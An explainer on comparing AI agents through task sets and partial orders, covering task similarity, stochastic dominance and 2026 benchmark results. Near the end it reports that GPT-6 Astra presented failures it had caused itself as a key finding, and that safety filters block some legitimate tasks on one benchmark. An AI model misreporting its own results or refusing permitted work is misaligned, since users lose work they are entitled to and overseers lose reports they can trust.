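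*Extended Intelligence* allows this response. It accepts comparisons whose tests keep the context fixed, and it grants that some changes in circumstances, such as the time of day, needn't count as a new context. It also says that one can compare agents on particular tasks even though the agents have no linear order, because performance has many dimensions. This nearly describes a partial order. The argument therefore rules out claims about what an agent can do that specify no context, but not comparisons of task sets that specify one.

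If a task's description includes its context, each new context adds tasks to the pool, which may reduce the number of pairs of agents that can be ranked. It can also be hard to give two agents the same context. If Otto's notebook is in his own shorthand, it won't help someone else as much as it helps him, but if each person brings their own notebook, they have different materials.

We also have to decide where the agent ends and the task begins. We could treat a man's notebook as part of the task, or treat the man with his notebook as a separate agent from the man alone. Either works if we make the same choice for every agent. Thórisson and colleagues count even the agent's body as part of the task and its surroundings, so the agent is only whatever controls the body. On this view, flying like a falcon is the task of controlling a falcon's body, so we can't conclude that a human mind couldn't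 do it just because people lack wings.

### When are two tasks alike?

Counting near-copies, such as six-digit and seven-digit sums, as one task requires a way to judge how similar tasks are. Thórisson and colleagues point out that aircraft engineers have this, because they can use physics to work out how a change in wind speed or angle of descent affects a flight. AI researchers have no comparable theory of tasks and choose their tests case by case. With one, they could compare two systems that had attempted different tasks by working out how the tasks were related.

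Their outline describes a world by a set of variables, their starting values and the rules by which they change. A goal is a set of values to reach, and there may also be values to avoid. Two tasks are closely related if they differ only slightly in their starting values or budgets. For example, moving the vehicle's starting position from 2 to 3 makes little difference to the driving task. Adding wind or hills makes the task more complex without changing its nature. Tennis and football are less closely related because they share fewer features. They do not specify how many features two tasks must share to count as one.

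Thórisson and colleagues also suggest comparing tasks numerically, by working out what proportion of all possible sequences of actions reach each task's goal. This is the chance that an agent acting at random would succeed. Repeating the calculation for different limits on time, energy and other resources places each task in a space where one can measure the distances between tasks. If an agent has to do two tasks in a row, the proportions multiply, so chances of 1 in 10 and 1 in 20 become 1 in 200. This helps with larger tasks, because direct calculation is feasible only for very small ones. However, tasks with the same chance of random success may have little else in common. For example, guessing a three-digit code and picking the right book from a shelf of a thousand both have a chance of 1 in 1,000.

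They say that a complete theory doesn't exist yet, but later work from the same group developed parts of it. *FraMoTEC* (Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) presents a framework for building test tasks out of modules and scaling them up or down. *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks* (Belenchia, 2021), a thesis supervised by Thórisson, examines the causal relationships a system has to understand to act in the physical world.

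*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes new tasks from new environments. A new task changes what the agent has to achieve, while a new environment changes how the world responds, what the agent can observe or which actions it can take. In a driving test, for example, moving the finish line creates a new task, while adding friction creates a new environment. This distinction classifies a change to a test but doesn't measure its size. For an agent that has been making stew, making soup and repairing the oven in the same kitchen both count as new tasks, even though repairing the oven is a much bigger change.

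Hernández-Orallo compares tasks by the methods that solve them. A task's difficulty is roughly the effort needed to find a method that passes it. Two tasks can be combined into a mixture by tossing a coin before each trial to decide which one the agent gets. If the mixture is no more difficult than the first task alone, the best method for the first task also handles the second, and the first task "covers" the second. Two tasks are equivalent if each covers the other. The distance between tasks X and Y is 2h(M) − h(X) − h(Y), where h is the difficulty function and M is an equal mixture of X and Y.

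This works well for the two kinds of sum. The usual column-by-column method adds seven-digit numbers as easily as six-digit ones, so the mixture is about as difficult as either task and the distance is close to zero, which is a reason to merge them. But a small distance means only that one method could do both tasks, not that a particular agent uses that method. A six-digit calculator still fails the longer sums, and after merging, the failure would show only in its score on the combined task.

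The distance is less helpful when one task is much easier than the other. Hernández-Orallo splits addition into sums of the form 0 + x, which are very easy, and all other sums. The general method handles both, so if the other sums have difficulty h, the mixture also has difficulty of about h. The distance between the two kinds of sums is then about 2h − h − 0, or h. The task of always pressing the left button is also very easy but unrelated to addition. If the agent can tell this task from the harder sums without effort, the distance between them is again about h. The distance therefore doesn't distinguish an easy special case of addition from an easy unrelated task. Hernández-Orallo leaves open whether the breadth of a task is a meaningful notion.

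## How common should incomparable agents be, and what can still be said about them?

Suppose a pool contains n tasks, and each of two agents can do each task with probability one half, independently of everything else. This case is extreme because the agents have no general ability, but it is easy to calculate.

For any one task there are four equally likely outcomes: both agents can do it, neither can, only A can, or only B can. A's task set contains B's if there is no task that only B can do. The chance of this is 3/4 for one task and (3/4)^n for n tasks. The chance that B's task set contains A's is the same. Adding the two chances counts identical task sets twice, so we subtract their probability, (1/2)^n. The chance that the two agents are ranked, counting ties as ranked, is therefore 2(3/4)^n − (1/2)^n. That is 87.5% for two tasks, about 11% for ten and 0.6% for twenty.

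Comparing scores instead of passes leaves even fewer pairs ranked. If scores are continuous, ties have probability zero, so A outscores B on each task with probability one half. The chance that the same agent wins all n tasks is 2^(1−n), which is 1 in 512 for ten tasks. A hundred such agents form 4,950 pairs, and with twenty tasks the chance that at least one pair is ranked is below 1%.

Two agents are least likely to be ranked when each has a one-half chance of passing each task. If the chance is 90%, their results differ less often, and with ten tasks they are ranked 64% of the time. With 100 tasks, that still falls to about 0.02%.

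### How many agents can be mutually unranked?

A group in which every pair is ranked is called a chain, and a group in which no pair is ranked is called an antichain (Mesinga Mwafise, 2024, *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets*). With ten tasks, a chain of different task sets has at most 11 members, because each set must contain at least one more task than the set below it. So any 12 agents with different task sets include at least one incomparable pair.

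Antichains can be far larger. By Sperner's theorem (1928), the largest antichain of subsets of n tasks has as many members as there are ways to choose half the tasks, rounding down if n is odd. For ten tasks, that is 252 of the 1,024 possible task sets, and for twenty it is 184,756.

To prove this, suppose an agent learns the ten tasks one at a time. It can do so in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and each order gives a chain of task sets from the empty set to the full pool. A set of k tasks lies on k!(10 − k)! of these chains, since the agent can learn those k tasks in any order and then the rest in any order. That number is smallest at k = 5, where it is 5! × 5! = 14,400. Two members of an antichain can't lie on the same chain, so the antichain has at most 3,628,800 / 14,400 = 252 members. The sets with exactly five tasks reach this limit.

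Sperner's theorem describes only what is possible. Real agents aren't spread evenly over the sets of five tasks, and people who are good at one thing are often good at others.

### What a shared ability changes

Suppose A is better than B on average, but its lead varies from task to task. Let k be A's average lead divided by the standard deviation of the lead. If the leads on different tasks are independent and normally distributed, A wins any one task with probability Φ(k), the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than k standard deviations above its mean. A wins all n tasks with probability Φ(k)^n.

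| Tasks | Passes, no shared ability | Scores, no shared ability | A leads by k = 1 | A leads by k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 6% | 42% | 89% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.2% | 18% | 79% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 0.0002% | 3% | 63% |
| 40 | 0.002% | under 0.000001% | 0.1% | 40% |

With a lead of k = 1, A wins 84% of tasks but almost never wins all forty. For an even chance of dominance, A needs a lead of about 1.5 standard deviations with ten tasks, 2.1 with forty and 3.2 with a thousand. So close competitors will nearly always be incomparable, but even in a large pool of tasks, dominance is realistic between agents that are far apart, such as an adult and a toddler or a program and a much later version of it.

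This also explains why a strong general factor, one dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores, does not guarantee dominance. The factor makes the stronger agent likely to win any given task, but to dominate, it must win all of them. Suppose the factor accounts for 80% of the variation on every task, so that scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.8 across agents. If two agents are one standard deviation apart on the factor, the stronger one leads by 0.89 on average. The lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.63, because each agent has its own strengths and weaknesses. This makes k about 1.4, so the stronger agent dominates with a probability of 44% for ten tasks and 4% for forty. Even a total score can leave the order of close pairs uncertain. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026)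 changed which test items counted. The rankings of language models stayed strongly correlated, but in four of five benchmarks, 31–47% of nearly tied pairs from different model families swapped places.

The independence assumption matters most when a pool contains near-copies of the same task. If forty tasks are four tasks in ten versions each, and an agent that wins one version wins them all, a lead of k = 1 gives dominance about 50% of the time instead of 0.1%. Noise, by contrast, makes incomparable pairs look more common in test results than they are, because an agent that is better at every task will still lose some by chance if each is tested only a few times.

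### Reporting the undominated agents

A partial order can rule agents out even when it ranks few pairs. An agent is undominated if no other agent in the comparison dominates it, and the set of undominated agents is often called the Pareto front. Of the three neighbours in the earlier table, only Ana and Carla are undominated.

This method assumes only that a higher score is better on each task. A user who has to choose one system can discard the dominated ones, but may find that there are none. With twenty tasks and no shared ability, the chance that any of 99 rivals dominates a given agent is below 1 in 10,000. In *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024) found no dominated systems among seven classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. They compared the classifiers' accuracy, training time and testing time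 on 80 data sets from the public collection OpenML.

Being undominated is also weak evidence that an agent is good, because one favourable result can be enough. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, compared 11 optimizers, procedures that search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. One of them, random search, tries points at random. On two-dimensional functions, they judged the optimizers by running time and the number of precision levels reached. In the nine most typical results, only one of the ten other optimizers ever dominated random search. When they instead compared running times on functions with between 2 and 40 dimensions, all ten others dominated it in the three most typical results.

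### Generalized stochastic dominance

Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, developed a method that ranks more pairs without putting weights on the criteria. It treats the data sets as random draws from a larger population. In the terms used here, the classifiers are agents and the data sets are tasks, except that each classifier gets several scores on each task. The definition has four steps:

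1. One list of scores is at least as good as another if it is at least as high on every criterion.
2. Where differences on a criterion are meaningful, improvements can be compared too. One improvement is at least as large as another if it is at least as large on every such criterion.
3. A utility function u gives each list of scores a number from 0 to 1. It is permissible if better lists get higher numbers and larger improvements bring larger increases.
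4. Classifier C dominates classifier C′ if E[u(C)] ≥ E[u(C′)] for every permissible u, where E[u(C)] is the average utility of C's scores over randomly drawn data sets.

If one permissible utility function favours C and another favours C′, C and C′ stay unranked. A computer can check this by searching for the permissible function least favourable to C.

The neighbours show how much depends on the second step. Each has one mark for each job. Suppose all four jobs are equally likely to come up. If the marks show only which attempt was better, Ana and Carla stay unranked, because Carla has the highest single mark and someone might value a ten enormously. But if a difference of two marks means the same anywhere on the scale, the only permissible utility functions are straight lines, and the method compares averages. Ana averages 7, Ben 5.5 and Carla 4.25, so all three are ranked. Generalized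 stochastic dominance therefore ranks agents by average score when each task has one score and differences between scores are meaningful. It leaves pairs unranked only when there are several criteria or when some differences have no meaning.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) compares language models using an intermediate standard, second-order stochastic dominance. Under this standard, one agent ranks above another if the average of its worst results is at least as high, whatever share of the results counts as "worst". Ana ranks above Carla because her worst mark is 6 against Carla's 2, her worst two average 6.5 against 2, and her average is also higher for the worst three and for all four. Every user who values higher marks, but values each extra mark no more than the one before, would therefore choose Ana for a job drawn at random.

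In 2023, Jansen and colleagues used generalized stochastic dominance to compare eight classifiers on 16 data sets. The three criteria were accuracy, how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, and the error in its predicted probabilities. Gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, ranked above all the others. Random forests and boosted stumps, two other methods that combine many trees, came next but were incomparable with each other.

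The method also has a threshold, δ, which excludes utility functions that give some improvements almost no value. Raising δ leaves fewer functions that could rank a pair differently, so it can add rankings but never remove them. At the highest possible threshold, random forests and boosted stumps were still incomparable, as were the lasso and the elastic net, two variants of linear regression. When the researchers ignored the sizes of differences and set δ to zero, the method ranked only two of the 28 pairs. Most of the rankings therefore came from treating the sizes of score differences as meaningful.

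Gradient boosting ranked first, but 16 data sets are a small sample, so its lead is uncertain. With δ at zero, no ranking was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With a tiny positive δ, all seven other methods were significantly better than a single decision tree, and gradient boosting was significantly better than every method except random forests and plain linear models.

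The comparison that produces the extra rankings ignores which task is which. Jansen and colleagues give an example in which one classifier has accuracies of 0.75, 0.85, 0.91 and 0.96 on four data sets, and another has 0.99, 0.91, 0.85 and 0.75. Both train slowly on the first and last data sets and fast on the middle two. Neither is at least as good on every data set, so ordinary dominance leaves them unranked. But three of the second classifier's results match three of the first's, and its remaining result is an accuracy of 0.99 where the first has 0.96, with the same training speed. Generalized stochastic dominance therefore ranks the second classifier higher. That ranking would mislead a user who works only with data like the fourth set, on which the second classifier scores 0.75 and the first 0.96. The same thing happened in the 2023 study, where ridge regression, a third linear variant,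 beat gradient boosting on all three criteria on the heart disease data.

The method thus avoids weights on criteria but not on tasks, because the population the tasks come from determines how much each kind of task counts. It also assumes that scores are comparable across tasks, so that an accuracy of 0.8 means the same on an easy data set as on a hard one. Jansen and colleagues say their method doesn't yet account for differences in difficulty. These assumptions may be tolerable for similar data sets, but they are much harder to defend for a pool that contains chess, cooking and tax returns, where nobody knows what population the tasks come from or how to compare scores between them.

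The results can also depend heavily on the criteria. In the 2024 study, which compared seven classifiers on time as well as accuracy, no classifier dominated the single decision tree, random forests or a nearest-neighbour method. The decision tree ranked above the other four classifiers, and none of the remaining 17 pairs could be ranked. In the 2023 study, which ignored time, the decision tree was the weakest of all. Jansen and colleagues say the method is mainly meant for checking whether a new algorithm could improve on those already available, rather than for finding the best one.

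Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, used it for a check of this kind. They compared human continuations of 50 passages with those that a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, generated under five rules for choosing the next word. Two of the researchers rated every text without knowing its source, and a formula supplied a third score. They found that none of the five rules dominated human writing. This shows only that human writing was not redundant, not that it was better than any of them. The result was also fragile, because the researchers could guarantee its significance only if at most one of the 50 passages was unrepresentative.

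### One partial order for each problem

Rodemann and Blocher keep the tasks separate. For each test problem, they rank the optimizers by dominance across the criteria, which gives one partial order per problem. They then measure how typical each order is by its depth, which runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of groups of orders that surround it, leaving out redundant groups. A group surrounds an order if that order includes every pairwise ranking the whole group agrees on, and only pairwise rankings found in at least one of the group's orders.

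Their main example compares three methods for training neural networks on eight test problems, by speed and final performance. Depth ranged from 0.65 for the most typical order to 0.29 for the least typical. The least typical order came from training a network to predict the text of *War and Peace* character by character, where the plainest method, stochastic gradient descent, beat two methods designed to improve on it. The researchers suspect this happened because the network's design was older than those used in the other seven problems. An average over all eight problems would have hidden this exception, which matters to someone training an older network.

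Among the 11 optimizers, on 21 problems, depth ranged only from 0.11 to 0.21, and no order had strong support. This may be partly because there were so many optimizers. Three items can be partially ordered in 19 ways and 11 items in more than a billion, so close agreement is much less likely with 11. Depth values therefore can't be compared directly when the number of items differs.

Orders of this kind can also help identify overstated claims. The developers of the optimizer DVC wrote that it was slightly worse than one rival on two of 13 problems and better on all the others. Rodemann and Blocher found that on the most typical problem, DVC was incomparable with a second rival, which beat it on at least one criterion. On the least typical problem, DVC ranked above only one of its six rivals.

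This approach assumes less than generalized stochastic dominance, since it doesn't use the sizes of differences or compare scores across problems. But it only describes the problems already tested, so it can't predict how optimizers will rank on a new one. Someone choosing an optimizer can learn which results are exceptional and look for a tested problem that resembles their own, but they get no recommendation.

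### When someone insists on a single ranking

Any partial order of finitely many agents can be extended to a total order that keeps all its rankings, called a linear extension. There are usually several. In the earlier example, where T ranks above P, Q and R, and P ranks above Q, there are three: T, R, P, Q; T, P, R, Q; and T, P, Q, R. A league table could accurately list T as first, P as second or third, Q as third or fourth, and R as anywhere from second to fourth.

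The number of linear extensions, meaning complete rankings consistent with the comparison, shows how much the comparison leaves undecided. When all seven classifiers in the 2024 study were undominated, no pair was ranked, so all 5,040 possible orders were linear extensions. Generalized stochastic dominance ranked four pairs, which reduced the number to 1,008.

Other methods produce a single ranking by voting or averaging, which can fail even when every criterion is clear. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examined results for 23 language models on 57 subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 was the fastest, and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, which counted as an advantage. If each criterion gets one vote, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two to one. Such cycles occurred in 51 of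 the 57 subjects.

Averaging each model's positions on the three criteria avoids cycles, but adding another model can then reverse the order of two models already ranked. On world history, Claude 3 Opus was ahead of GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than both. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered only Claude's position on speed, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead overall. Adding a model reversed rankings in this way in 44 subjects. Nitsure and colleagues also convert their comparisons into a full ranking, by averaging how clearly each model beats or loses to all the others, and that ranking can change too when someone adds or removes a model. Ordinary dominance and generalized stochastic dominance avoid this problem because they compare two agents using only those agents' scores.

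A majority vote gives a consistent ranking under some conditions. One is that the models can be arranged in a single line so that, on every criterion, scores fall steadily on either side of the best model. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and criteria, and in 1,426 of them this condition held for all 57 subjects. Evaluators can check for it before publishing a ranking.

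Someone choosing one of the three models for formal logic doesn't need to rank all three. All of them are undominated, so the choice depends on what the job requires. If wrong answers would cause problems and a delay of a fraction of a second wouldn't, GPT-4 is the right choice despite the cycle.

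## Do today's AI systems fall into a single order?

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others. When Google released Gemini 3, for example, it published a table in which the model led on nineteen benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Such tables are now common, according to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. If this is because some models have more of one general ability than others, incomparable agents might be rare in practice, even if they are common in theory.

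### What a correlation between tests shows

A correlation measures how closely scores on one test follow scores on another across a group of systems. It is 1 when the two rise together exactly, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. A rank correlation does the same using only the systems' order on each test.

Principal component analysis summarises many correlations at once. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across the systems, called the first principal component. The share of total variation this sum accounts for indicates how well one number can replace the full list of scores. With twelve tests and many systems, that share ranges from just over one twelfth (about 8%) when the tests are unrelated to 100% when they are perfectly correlated.

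Here are invented scores for six models, three old and three new:

| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Old 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Old 3 | 12 | 8 |
| New 1 | 88 | 92 |
| New 2 | 90 | 90 |
| New 3 | 92 | 88 |

The six models, three old and three new, do not fall into a single order, even though the correlation between the tests is 0.997 and the first component accounts for 99.8% of the variation. Within each generation, a model that scores higher on X scores lower on Y, so no two models from the same generation are comparable. Dominance ranks only the nine pairs that consist of an old model and a new one.

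The correlation is high because the group mixes weak models with strong ones. Dropping the old models lowers it from 0.997 to −1, but doesn't affect whether New 1 dominates New 2, which depends only on those two models' scores. In general, a correlation can change whenever someone adds or removes a member of the group.

If dominance ranked every pair of models in a group, every test would put the models in the same order, and every rank correlation between tests would be 1, ties aside. Lower correlations therefore mean that some models are incomparable or that the scores contain noise.

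### How much one scale explains

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some of these correlations may rest on as few as five models. With five models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9.

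Many pairs of models can be incomparable even when the rank correlation between two tests is 0.68. If scores on the tests jointly follow a normal distribution, two randomly chosen models rank in opposite orders on them about 25% of the time at that correlation, and about 20% of the time at 0.79. Those pairs remain incomparable no matter how many more tests the models take.

Epoch AI uses the agreement between benchmarks to place models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch, the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Epoch estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that have taken several of them, and models score higher for doing better on harder benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

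Epoch can now also calculate how likely one model is to be more capable than another, and it puts the probability at 99% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2. But the two models rank differently on Epoch's separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The 99% is the probability that GPT-6 Astra is higher on the combined scale, and the probability that it dominates Fable 5.1 must be far lower.

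Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from different developers under the same conditions. On 6 July 2026 the leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a single model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. Of these, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks Zhu selected, which cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, following instructions and simulated professional work. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, and every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. Zhu also ran a parallel analysis, which compares the components with those of random data of the same shape, and found that only the first was larger than chance would produce.

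Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found much the same for 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and each benchmark's loading, which measures how strongly it is tied to the factor, was above 0.76. Their scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so this isn't independent confirmation. Both shares are higher than the 40–60% that Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives as typical for the first component in human test batteries.

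Zhu's 79.4% is close to the 80% in the earlier example of a strong general factor, so two closely matched models would still usually be incomparable. If Zhu's twelve benchmarks were all equally correlated, a model one standard deviation ahead of another on the factor would score higher on all twelve only about 30% of the time.

### Why mixing old and new models strengthens the correlations

Real data sets can resemble the six invented models. One benchmark in Epoch's collection measures how long a task a model can complete, and it covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any other benchmark would rank those two the same way. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so it is more likely to disagree with other benchmarks. A benchmark can therefore correlate strongly with others simply because people have run it on a wider range of models.

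One way to check for this is to subtract from each score the score expected of a model released on that date. Krakauer did this for 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment using a related measure, the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common. That share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the data are compatible with anything from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

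Differences in size can have the same effect as differences in age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from another leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. Larger models do better on most tests, so a group of large and small models will show high correlations between test scores even if models of the same size don't differ in any general way.

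In both studies, the first component stays large after adjusting for release date, so these results don't show that the general factor is an illusion. Newer models are better, as Zhu points out, so the adjustment removes real progress along with any distortion. But most people choose between models that are available at the same time, so they learn less from a single score than the unadjusted share suggests.

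### Is there one ability behind the scores?

Epoch also examined what the first component leaves out. It took benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component accounted for only about half the variation in these scores, and the second was barely larger than random data would produce. The second component's largest positive weights were on tests in which a model operates a computer, does simulated office work or plays a game about building factories. Its largest negative weights were on tests of video, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. The analyst named this component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. The five that scored lowest all came from OpenAI.

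Epoch describes two possible explanations for why the first component dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers work on each. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

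In a deep world, a new model with more of the underlying ability should rank above its predecessor, because it should be able to do everything the predecessor could, apart from some noise. In a contingent world, a developer can neglect one ability while improving another, so the old and new models may be incomparable, each able to do tasks the other can't.

Epoch suggests testing this by checking whether a benchmark that measures something unusual still correlates with general capability. In a similar study, Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests and gave them to ten models. The combined score had a 0.86 correlation with the average of standard benchmarks, which supports the deep view. But one test, which asks for the missing picture in a pattern, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about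 −0.6 to 0.7, so this result can't settle the question.

The same study found that the answer format could change which model scored higher. On 200 text puzzles with eight answers to choose from, Grok 4 Fast got 69% right and GPT-5 got 54%. When the models had to write out their answers to the same puzzles, GPT-5 got 60.5% and Grok 4 Fast got 55.5%. If each format counts as a separate task, the two models are incomparable. But the second gap is only ten puzzles and may be due to chance.

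Zhu tested whether a single number loses useful information by predicting scores on each benchmark from scores on the other eleven. For the four benchmarks of professional work, the average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and a three-factor summary accounted for 81%. This small improvement disappeared with decision-tree methods, although those were less accurate overall. A single number captures most of what these benchmarks measure, but probably not all.

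Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening as models specialise. The argument rests partly on how much of the variation on four benchmarks the first component accounted for in successive periods:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

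The fall from 92% to 64% coincides with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer warns that the last period has only four models, too few to confirm that a second factor has appeared, and they are also too few to show that the first has weakened. In a small sample, the first component captures a lot of chance variation. With four models and four unrelated tests, it would account for around 60% of the variation on average. The tests may also be part of the problem. Several were becoming too easy, and Krakauer notes that scores near the maximum differ too little to be useful for this kind of analysis.

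Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This average is weak evidence of trade-offs because it mostly follows from the arithmetic of removing the component. The first component weights the five tests almost equally, so removing it leaves each model with scores that add up to about zero. A model that is above expectation on one test must then be below it on others, which by itself produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pattern among the pairs is more informative. Competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding, which suggests that models of similar overall strength differ in which tests they do well on.

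### Does Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra dominate?

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026, are the top two models on Artificial Analysis' overall index. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) compares them on several individual tests. The table gives their scores on two of these tests and shows which model did better on three more.

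| Test | What the model has to do | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-3D | Build interactive 3D scenes | 1,271 | 1,318 |
| AA-Robotics | Understand, plan and act in the physical world | 75 | 79 |
| CritPt, hard subset | Reason about physics | higher | lower |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Answer factual questions | higher | lower |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer hard questions of reasoning and knowledge | higher | lower |

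Neither model dominates the other, because each scores higher on at least one test. Splitting the tests into smaller tasks wouldn't change this, as long as doing better on a smaller task never lowers the score on the whole test.

Noise could still make two models look incomparable if one model's leads were all luck, but Astra's lead on AA-3D probably isn't luck. AA-3D scores are Elo ratings based on human graders' judgments of the scenes. On the usual Elo scale, a 47-point lead means that graders would prefer Astra's scene about 57% of the time. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable, from 55 tasks. If Astra's rating is about as uncertain and the errors are independent, two equally good models would end up this far apart only about 1% of the time.

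Fable's leads are harder to judge without the margins. The CritPt subset has only 40 questions, so a small lead there would mean little. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so its results are more reliable.

Two overall scores rank Fable and Astra in opposite orders. Fable scores 65 on the Intelligence Index, about three points more than Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. But Astra comes first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report scores of 19.3% for Astra and 16.4% for Fable. If every task counts equally, the gap is about six tasks, which could easily be luck. Kan and colleagues also describe Astra as bad at software engineering, so it leads overall despite being weak in at least one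 field.

Safety filters lower both models' scores on GDPx, because they sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Kan and colleagues see reasons both to count blocked tasks as failures, since the user doesn't get the work done, and to leave those fields out, since a refusal isn't a lack of intelligence. Under the definition of a task set used here, a blocked task is a failure, because the agent doesn't reach the pass mark. A developer could therefore enlarge a model's task set by relaxing a filter, without making the model more capable.

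Epoch's study of real work found a much larger gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch gives models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results against the standard it expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied for the lead at 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in the November round, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the ECI.

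So two models can score equally on a scale built from dozens of benchmarks and still differ widely on other work. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks might miss such differences because many include only tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for them. In the October round, models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that needed judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

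Fable's average lead of 17 points doesn't show that it did better on every task, so it isn't evidence of dominance. The lead disappears if we compare task sets instead of scores. None of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard on any task, so with that standard as the pass mark, all six task sets are empty and inclusion treats the models as equal. This result depends partly on the choice of tasks. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If the task had stayed in the pool, Fable 5.1 would have ranked strictly above any model that passed nothing.

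Models from the same developer can be incomparable too. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, alongside GPT-6.2 Astra. Sol scores lower than Astra on the Intelligence Index, AA-3D and AA-Robotics. But Sol guesses less often than Astra when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question (55% of the time against 59%). Sol is also incomparable with its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis found that the new version gained two points on the Intelligence Index but lost 14 on a test of answering questions about software, where it left out key facts more often.

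## Can weighting the tasks produce a single ranking?

A simple way to rank every pair of agents is to give each task a weight, multiply each agent's scores by the weights and add up the results. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, so the total is a weighted average. Any two agents can then be compared by their totals. But someone has to choose the weights, and for two agents that were incomparable before, that choice determines which one ranks higher.

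### What the weights decide

Suppose the pool has finitely many tasks. Agent A weakly dominates agent B exactly when A's weighted total is at least as high as B's under every weighting.

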